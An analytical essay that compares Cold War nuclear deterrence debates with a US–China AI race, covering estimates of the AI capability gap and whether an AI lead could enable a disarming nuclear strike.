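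In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter argued that the United States should not try to preserve its ability to limit damage in a nuclear war with China. China's growing arsenal was eroding that ability, and they thought preserving it was technically infeasible. They also thought that trying would add nothing to American deterrence, while it would worsen relations with China and make nuclear escalation in a crisis more likely.

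The technical dispute was over whether China could protect its truck-mounted missiles from an American attack. Glaser and Fetter suggested that China could drive them into mountains and tunnels, use decoys, communicate by landline and jam American satellites. In an exchange of letters (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017), the political scientist Brendan Green and the nuclear analyst Austin Long replied that this analysis left out how the United States could respond. They argued that sensors that record many wavelengths might tell a decoy from a real launcher, and that launchers in a tunnel could be trapped if its entrances had been found. Mountain roads are also few and steep, so a launcher climbing one slowly would be easy to hit.

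Green and Long added that a missile crew in a long war has to refuel, rest and report to headquarters, and each of these can give away its position. China could protect itself by allowing officers to launch without orders from the top, but authoritarian governments tend to fear giving officers that power. Soviet leaders hated the idea, and their procedure required at least three members of the high command to authorise a launch and two generals to generate parts of the code.

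Glaser and Fetter accepted that every countermeasure has its own countermeasure, but they thought it mattered more which country could afford to keep competing. They saw China as rich, technically advanced and better able to compete than the Soviet Union had been. This seems right in the long term, although it doesn't rule out the United States being ahead for several years.

Kroenig objected that Glaser and Fetter had set too high a standard. He thought any president would want to save as many people as possible, so even a partial ability to limit damage was valuable. Glaser and Fetter replied that survivors in a ruined country would face famine and disease, and that the money needed to limit damage might save more lives elsewhere. They also thought that competing for the advantage would make war more likely.

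Weapons and defences that would reduce deaths in a nuclear war can still increase the expected number of deaths if building them makes war more likely. Suppose a country spends hundreds of billions of dollars to reduce American deaths in an all-out war from 100 million to 90 million. If this raises the chance of that war from 1 percent to anything above 1.11 percent, expected deaths go up. If the same spending could reduce deaths to 5 million, the chance of war could rise almost twentyfold before expected deaths went up. This objection to seeking superiority is therefore much weaker near primacy. The danger lies before that point, when a country has paid for the arms race and alarmed its rival but would still lose most of its cities in a war.

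The two sides also disagreed about what China would do with vulnerable missiles during a conventional war. Glaser and Fetter feared that it might use some of them before the United States could destroy them. Green and Long saw a contradiction, because Glaser and Fetter had also claimed that existing American forces would deter China from limited nuclear attacks. Glaser and Fetter answered that China would probably, but not always, be deterred, and that in a desperate war, fear of losing its missiles could lead it to use them sooner. Their two claims are consistent, but nobody knows how likely such a war is.

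### Had the superpowers ever accepted it?

Long and Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States never stopped trying to escape mutual vulnerability. If that vulnerability were permanent, the great powers should have stopped trying once they recognised it. Long and Green also argued that the US intelligence effort had considerable success in finding submarines and mobile missiles. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for periods of the Cold War. It had also apparently developed electronic techniques to disable the systems that Soviet leaders would use to order retaliation.

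Green developed the argument in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which draws on declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. *Just Like Yesterday* explains that, in Green's view, the survivability of weapons changed over time and differed by weapon type and between the superpowers. A government that thought it might lose its ability to retaliate, or might take away its rival's, had good reason to keep competing. An ISSF policy roundtable credits Green and Long, along with Lieber and Press, with showing that the United States never fully accepted the premises of mutual vulnerability.

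Defenders of the older theory had also noticed the competition, but they blamed it on bureaucracies or muddled thinking. Sauer explained American primacy in the same way, describing how Defense Department officials had resisted plans for deep cuts to the arsenal in 1993 and 1994. Green and the other sceptics think the competition was too persistent and too well aimed at Soviet weak points to be a mistake.

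The sceptics' case is persuasive as history but weaker as an argument about what governments should do. Green himself points out that the theory of the nuclear revolution began as a set of ideas for changing American policy, and those ideas could be right even if governments ignored them. In their 2007 reply, Lieber and Press describe the American effort to regain primacy after the early 1960s as fruitless. Trailing submarines is also easier than sinking them all. If the US Navy had a 90 percent chance of sinking each of ten Soviet submarines, it would have sunk all ten only about 35 percent of the time, and one survivor could carry dozens of warheads. Even so, Soviet doubts about keeping a secure second strike were a reason to build more weapons, whether or not an American attack would have worked.

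### How Russia and China responded

*The End of MAD?* drew an angry reaction in Russia. In *Beyond MAD*, Safranchuk (2006) writes that Russian commentators called the argument illogical and irresponsible and speculated about why it was published. President Vladimir Putin promised to spend more on defence to check American nuclear primacy.

Russia then changed the types of weapons it had more than the number. It replaced old missiles with new ones, many of them carried on trucks, and built a new class of missile submarine. In March 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to get past American defences, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Russian military stockpile was about 4,300 warheads in early 2025, slightly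 smaller than in 2013.

China's response was much larger. Sauer wrote in 2007 that China had between 80 and 130 nuclear weapons, about 30 of them with intercontinental range, and that it could apparently live with the imbalance. In 2021, commercial satellite images showed China building roughly 300 missile silos in its northern deserts. It has also put more missiles on trucks, kept submarines on patrol and built satellites and radars that can warn of an attack. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China's deployed force to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years.

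By Schelling's reasoning, some of China's nuclear buildup should make it less likely to fire early, but its silos could have the opposite effect. American warheads can destroy them, so they are most useful if China launches before those warheads arrive, and China has been moving towards the ability to do that. It is now less vulnerable to a surprise attack, but at greater risk of launching on a false alarm.

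The silos also gave American planners more targets. Aiming two or three warheads at each of 300 silos takes 600 to 900 warheads, and the United States wanted to cover Russian weapons as well. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. China's new silos increase the number of warheads a country needs if it plans to destroy them, but not if it plans only to retaliate against cities and industry.

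New START, the last binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to keep them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump let the treaty lapse and called for a better one. Both countries have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles.

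In January 2025 Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States that was to include interceptors in orbit, and in May he put its cost at $175 billion. Russia and China had already called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement. Even with accurate warheads, the United States could not be sure of destroying every enemy missile in a first strike, and the shield would work best against the few that survived. Russia and China can answer by building more missiles, or weapons that fly around the shield.

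### Safety or more weapons?

American policy may not be the main cause of China's build-up. Chinese leaders may also want the status of a first-rank nuclear power, or more freedom to act against Taiwan. Green and Long doubted that American restraint would have reassured them, because China had objected even to a regional missile defence system that posed no threat to its long-range missiles. Many of the sensors that could find Chinese launchers are also needed for conventional war, so the United States would have bought them anyway.

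Giving up the American advantage might have led other countries to build nuclear weapons. Robert Gallucci, a former diplomat, observes in *In Denial?*, a debate about American nuclear strategy, that Japan and South Korea doubt American protection and are considering arsenals of their own. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, who both worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, agree with him that presidents must take the risk of an arms race into account.

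Still, the predictions of 2006 and 2007 offer a rough test. Sauer expected neither Russia nor China to do much about American primacy. Lieber and Press were closer to the truth when they warned that better American counterforce weapons could push both to modernise and expand their arsenals. But they also expected the balance to keep moving in America's favour, and it has not done so against China. China has several times as many warheads as in 2006, and a disarming strike would now have to find or destroy hundreds more launchers. If American counterforce helped to cause that growth, it also helped to end the chance of a disarming strike that Lieber and Press had described. The United States may have gained some bargaining power in the meantime, but there is little evidence of it.

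## How does an AI lead differ from a larger arsenal?

When the United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, McNamara could explain why it had enough. Extra warheads added little once a country could destroy its rival. Satellites could count the other side's silos, a rival needed years of industrial work to catch up, and the government owned every weapon. An AI lead differs on all four points, and each difference changes the argument about parity.

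### More capability keeps paying

AI does not seem to reach a point where further capability stops being useful. A model that can do a day's programming is valuable, one that can do a month's is more valuable, and either can help its owner's researchers build the next model. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and that even an old and crude one transforms its position. They contrast this with AI, whose value rises gradually with its performance, as the value of engines did.

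Jervis argued that a country able to retaliate can ignore its rival's extra weapons. This argument is weaker for AI if the value of a country's AI depends on how much better it is than its rival's, because two equal rivals would then still have a reason to race.

More capability may not help in every use, though. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out that a slightly older model might be good enough for most business, most crime and core military work such as logistics and intelligence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Mozilla found that either kind was good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

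The same lag in months can mean a larger capability gap when AI progress is faster. The evaluator METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in human working hours. Using METR's data, Mozilla calculated that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model could. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long. The laggard would then face a much stronger opponent, though not necessarily one that could dominate it.

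### The missile gap

Silos, submarines and test explosions give outsiders some evidence of a country's nuclear forces, though stored warheads are harder to count. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within a week of the explosion.

An AI company can train a stronger model and use it for months without telling anyone. Satellites can photograph its data centre, and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but neither method reveals how good the model is. Hatz describes a more hopeful analysis by Mauricio Baker, who argued in 2023 that inspectors could make the problem manageable by focusing on chips. That might let governments check how much computing power a rival has, but it wouldn't tell them what the rival has built with it.

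The American missile gap scare of 1957 to 1961 shows what can happen when governments have to guess at a rival's strength. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched *Sputnik* on the same type of rocket that October. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages.

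U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found very few signs of missile bases, but there might have been bases in areas the planes had not flown over. The agencies therefore relied on guesses about what Soviet industry could produce. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy.

American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high. Historians often put the number of operational missiles at four.

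John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the supposed Soviet lead in missiles and, as president, carried out a large missile build-up even after his officials knew that the United States was ahead. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff by announcing that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. He had other motives, but he also wanted to close a real gap that the United States now knew about.

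Underestimating or overestimating an AI lead could do harm. If American companies think China is one month behind when it is six months behind, they may skip safety tests that they have time to run. If Chinese leaders believe an American company is close to superintelligence, they may attack a project that was never going to succeed. The people who supply the estimates may also benefit from a particular answer, as the Air Force did. A company that wants lighter regulation or public money has a reason to describe the rival country as close behind.

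During the Cold War, the Soviet Union trailed the United States and was the more secretive of the two. In AI, secrecy favours the United States. American researchers can download the best open-weight Chinese models and test them as much as they like, while Chinese analysts cannot examine a model that an American company keeps to itself.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the gap start with a test score and work backwards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each open-weight model, when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index of many tests. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does so for hacking skills alone. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own hacking tests, some in simulated computer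 networks. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a broader estimate, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation.

| What the estimate covers | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight Chinese model, on a general index | 64 days on 4 November 2026, 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models on another general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
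| Length of tasks that open-weight models can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Chinese AI compared with American | 3 to 12 months | CNAS, via Huxiu |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. They roughly indicate the national gap because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, by Raschka's measure. If a Chinese company has a stronger closed model, the national gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

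The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December because no better Chinese model came out in that time. The previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have reached about 195 days just before its successor's weights appeared, and then dropped to 64 days. A newspaper could therefore report that China was falling behind or catching up, depending on the week. Raschka also counts from the day a model's weights become public. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, had already released K3.1 Pro in October, so its real lag was a little shorter.

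Hacking tests have shown a wider gap than general ones, so a model three months behind on a general index can be far behind on a skill that matters for security. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. On the hardest measure, the leading American models produced a complete attack in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder.

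Kimi K3.1 Pro did better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new simulated networks to compare it with a closed Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally well, though neither completed the hardest network. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held, after narrowing from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both countries' models had become much more dangerous in the meantime, which a stable gap in months does not show.

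Public tests may make a trailing developer seem closer to the leader than it is, because developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with published questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. If the same bias persists, the smaller numbers in the table understate the gap.

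Percentages are an even worse measure of the gap, because two very unequal models can both come close to full marks on an easy test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. If the best American model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and the best Chinese one 94, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes.

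Countries with equally good models can still differ in computing power, which affects how many copies of a model each can run and how fast it can build the next. In early 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in their data, and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's machines and are now old. Smuggled chips would also be missing from many counts. Still, a country with five times the computing power could remain well ahead of a rival with equally good models, much as an air force with five times as many of the same aircraft would.

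All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose American companies lead by three months in public models, their private models are four months ahead of their products, and Chinese companies' private models are one month ahead of theirs. The true gap is then six months. If the Chinese private models were four months ahead and the American ones one month ahead, there would be no gap.

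The evidence supports a gap of roughly three to seven months between released models, probably wider for hacking than for general work. It isn't enough to confidently estimate the gap between the best existing models, which may be unreleased.

### A lead that rivals can copy

Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up in nuclear weapons, and its first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. The weights of a trained AI model, however, are a computer file, so a thief who copied them would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it.

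A rival can also catch up without stealing a model. It can distil a better one, which means training its own model on the better model's answers, or it can read published research and work out the rest. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add that better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

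Distillation has limits. The Decoder raised reliance on distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. That would make sense if the American models refused most requests to write attacks, because their answers would then contain little hacking skill to copy. A copied model also starts to fall behind when the original's developer builds a better one.

Nobody can recall a copy of an AI model once it has spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasted nuclear assets, which are easy to notice, with openly released models, whose spread hardly anyone can stop. UK AISI similarly notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after downloading it.

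The argument for superiority therefore looks weaker for AI, since even the American lead in missile launchers lasted far longer than a few months. Hatz reports a related warning from the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even security as tight as the project's would leave rival AI teams close behind, so a leader that put off its safety research until the last moment would have very little time for it.

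A lead that fades quickly gives the laggard less reason to act desperately now, because it expects to match today's best model within months. But it gives the leader more reason to use its advantage before losing it, as some American officers wanted to do before the first Soviet bomb. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how fast AI is improving. Both sides can wait if a few months make little difference, but if those months might be decisive, the laggard cannot count on ever catching up.

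### A lead that belongs to companies

McNamara could stop adding missiles because they belonged to his department. The leading AI models belong to companies, whose managers decide what to build and when to release it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares these managers with the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A launch would kill people within half an hour, whereas a model's release could lead to harm on a similar scale later, if people misused the model. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of something so powerful and so widely usable.

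AI companies also sell access to their models, and the revenue can pay for better ones, whereas an arsenal costs its owner money every year. But selling access gives every customer some of the leader's power and lets rivals train their own models on its answers. A company that kept its best model secret would protect its technical lead but lose the revenue that sustains it.

The laggard can take some of that revenue by selling cheaper models, even if they are less capable. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60 percent as much. The CNAS report says that some Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. If enough customers settle for a model that is a few months behind the leader's, the leader will have less money to stay in front. By contrast, the Soviet Union could not weaken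 the American arsenal by offering cheaper warheads to American allies.

Private ownership also makes parity harder to negotiate. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, each could order his own armed forces to comply. An American president who agreed with China to keep AI models roughly equal would have to bind several companies that are also competing with one another. A company might hold back if China were its only competitor, but press on for fear of losing customers to another American firm. But companies would have commercial reasons to object if a government tried to use their lead for military advantage, which may make some uses of superiority less likely.

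### Is the nuclear comparison worth making?

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the nuclear analogy mostly misleads governments. They argue that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons work like an export cartel, in which a few countries control the plutonium and enriched uranium that everyone else needs. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced ones, but smugglers have moved many of them to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Export controls can delay the leader's rivals but can't keep the technology from them permanently. Horowitz and Kahn would rather governments copy the bodies that set standards for aviation and medicines than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

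Gibbons worries more about how the comparison affects officials' thinking. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks Washington needs time and space to deal with AI's dangers. She sees one use for the comparison, which is to show how risky it is to leave enormous decisions to single individuals.

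Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are very different. The 43 works in her review apply nuclear history to four kinds of problem: how to govern a new technology in its early years, how rival states should behave, what international institutions to build and how to regulate dangerous industries at home. Few recommend copying a nuclear policy outright. Many borrow ideas such as deterrence and stability to help describe where AI differs. Some draw warnings from nuclear history. Most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress how poorly the IAEA model would fit AI, which Hatz counts as a lesson learned. Others use the bold 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments have seriously discussed equally radical proposals before.

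This is a good reply to Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who mainly object to copying institutions. It is less convincing against Gibbons. A scholar can borrow the word "deterrence" and list the differences in a footnote, but a minister who hears "Manhattan Project" may conclude that the country must race. Hatz's sample also favors the comparison, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, which would leave out most writers who thought the exercise pointless.

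The analyst Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By analogy, they expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The nuclear powers could recognise stability when each saw that the other could retaliate, but two AI powers would have to recognise it without seeing each other's best models or knowing how much capability is enough.

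## Could an AI lead be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival?

Many calls to win the AI race rest on the belief that a lead of a few months could become permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons.

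The argument that an AI lead could be decisive has four steps. First, AI takes over most AI research. The first developer to reach that point then improves its models faster than its rivals can, so a small lead widens. Its government uses the better models to design weapons and automate factories. Finally, the rivals run out of time to catch up or protect themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of such views, adds that past a certain point the leader could supposedly keep its advantage indefinitely.

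The first step looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote. AI systems now write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and the tasks they can complete are rapidly getting longer. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields and that Anthropic is training its models in electrical engineering. AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, where the models are strongest, but weapons research also needs physical reasoning, where Pimpale thinks they are still weak.

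Automating AI research could greatly widen the capability gap between two countries without giving the leader more time to use its advantage. Suppose the countries are six months apart, and automation makes AI research ten times as fast. In the six months before the laggard automates its own research, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If the laggard then speeds up just as much, it still matches each of the leader's models six months after it is built.

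The leader gains time only if it speeds up more than its rival does. Pimpale thinks this is fairly likely, because a country with stronger AI can use it to improve its AI faster. Companies also stay close to one another today partly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and governments might stop that.

For the third step, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

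### What could slow the leader down

A weapons project requires physical work as well as thinking. Suppose a new missile takes ten years to develop, including four years of building and testing. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take four years, making it only two and a half times as fast. Pimpale accepts this limit, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Better simulations might reduce the number of tests, but a government would be unlikely to rely for its survival on a weapon that had worked only in a simulation.

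Organisations also take time to change. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. The strategist Iskander Rehman discusses Ding's work in an article for the Modern War Institute. A country's ability to absorb these technologies often matters more than having invented them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point when he told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

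Ding's argument counts more against a sudden industrial boom than against a single weapons programme. A government can give one well-funded project the best models without waiting for every factory and hospital to adopt them, and AI agents may do some of the adapting themselves. But the most ambitious versions of the third step also need the boom, because they rely on robots building factories that build more robots until the leader can outproduce everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that authoritarian countries might grow faster in such a boom because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. On that reasoning, an American lead in AI could turn into a Chinese lead in industry.

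The rival can also copy the leader's advances. Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that no technical advantage in military competition lasts very long, because others imitate it or find something better. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States is unlikely to overpower China if Chinese models always stay nearly as good as American ones, but that a shortage of chips could hold China back even if it had the same models.

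CNAS's August 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI* describes how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It holds that AGI does not automatically lead to dominance. This usefully corrects the four-step argument, which treats power as a single quantity. A lead can affect hacking and intelligence analysis within weeks, because those depend mostly on software. New weapons take longer because they need test ranges and production lines, and economic growth takes longer still to change what a country can force others to do.

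Timing is the weakest point in the argument that an AI lead could be decisive. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming nuclear strike. The present gap between released American and Chinese models is roughly three to seven months. Unless automation makes that gap several times longer, the lagging country will have AI as capable as the AI that designed the weapons long before the leader finishes building them.

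### The rival still has nuclear weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two kinds of AI-based dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in every contest short of nuclear war but would still have to fear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear retaliation and could decide its rivals' fate, so only this second kind would give it a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

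Dominance in areas other than nuclear weapons may give a country less leverage over a nuclear-armed rival than it seems. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage has let Washington dictate to Moscow or Pyongyang on matters they care about deeply. Even a very large boost from AI might leave the leader in much the same position.

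The leader has to be able to disarm its rival, and since long before modern AI, strategists have argued about whether that is possible. A successful attack must destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to retaliate or intercept whatever the rival launches, and in practice it must do some of each. Pimpale thinks the most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, like the one Lieber and Press modelled. In that case, the attacker has to find a handful of submarines at sea and hit the rival's other weapons before they can launch.

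### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and engineers have made modern submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale lists several ways a country with cheap engineering labour might still find them. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, even stationary ones. Underwater drones could then follow a submarine once it was found. AI would help combine these weak signals and let the drones operate on their own.

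All of these methods have limits that better software doesn't remove. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that small drones have little room for batteries and that communicating under water is difficult. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a great many sensors. The submarines' owner can also jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. That forecast would be much less reassuring if AI produced a century of progress in ten years.

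AI should help more on land, where the attacker already has far more satellite images than its analysts can study. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a program to recognise them. But a truck can keep moving after it is found. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine on a low, fast path could take about ten minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres. With the same truck speed and warhead as in the earlier example, the attacker would need eight warheads to cover the area the truck could reach in that time, even if AI analysed the image instantly. A hundred moving trucks would require 800 warheads, more than half the number New START allowed the United States to deploy. The attacker would need far fewer if it could track the trucks continuously and correct each missile's aim in flight.

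The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani mentioned netting over roads and dummy trucks, and Winter-Levy suggested driving faster.

Rehman goes further, arguing that AI could help the side hiding its submarines or other weapons as much as the side searching for them. AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed, or direct a swarm of underwater drones that each imitate the sound of a missile submarine. If one real submarine sails with nine convincing imitations, the attacker has to find and destroy all ten to be sure of destroying the real one. Rehman expects any lead in this contest to be brief and hard to assess at the time. This seems right for two countries with similar AI. But a country with much weaker models might produce fakes that its rival's AI detects, and the weaker country would not know that they had failed.

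### Hitting silos before the missiles leave

Better guidance would make silos even easier to destroy. Pimpale expects warheads to miss by only a few metres on average, which would allow much smaller warheads and might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the main moral and political objections to a first strike. But deaths would stay that low only if the attack worked, since a few surviving missiles could kill millions in the attacker's own cities.

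The attacker also has to hit the silos before their missiles launch. Pimpale thinks the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, while missiles from nearby submarines could hit inland targets in under 10. Hackers might add to the delay by disrupting communications or making officers doubt their screens. AI can already find software flaws, so Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system, though he calls it the hardest to assess.

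An attacker using AI to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal would face considerable obstacles. The defender can also use AI to find and repair the flaws the attacker hopes to exploit. If the attacker breaks in early to prepare, the defender may discover the intrusion and could mistake it for the start of a war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that nuclear arsenals may resist interference because much of their technology is relatively simple. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

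Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its high command stopped responding. Disrupting communications could still give the attacker some time, but the attacker would need to have found the submarines already.

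### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale explains the economics of missile defence with an example. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the laggard has the advantage, because it can add 100 missiles for $100 million and the leader must spend $1 billion to stop them. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the leader can stop those 100 missiles for $10 million, and the laggard can no longer overcome the defence by building more.

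The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Interceptor price | Missile price | Interceptors per missile | Leader's cost for each $1 the laggard spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting point | $10 million | $1 million | 1 | $10 |
| Interceptors become 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper | $100,000 | $1 million | 1 | $0.10 |
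| As above, but each missile takes four shots | $100,000 | $1 million | 4 | $0.40 |
| As above, and missiles become 10 times cheaper | $100,000 | $100,000 | 4 | $4 |

Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but that would only bring the leader level with its rival. The example requires a hundredfold saving.

Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration 21 to 22 percent, which left 31 to 51 percent for making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

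The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production, and some of it might. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, and a factory making thousands of trackers could spread those costs over more units. Defence products also carry extra paperwork and security costs that AI could reduce. Large savings are possible, but a hundredfold saving would need nearly everything to go well.

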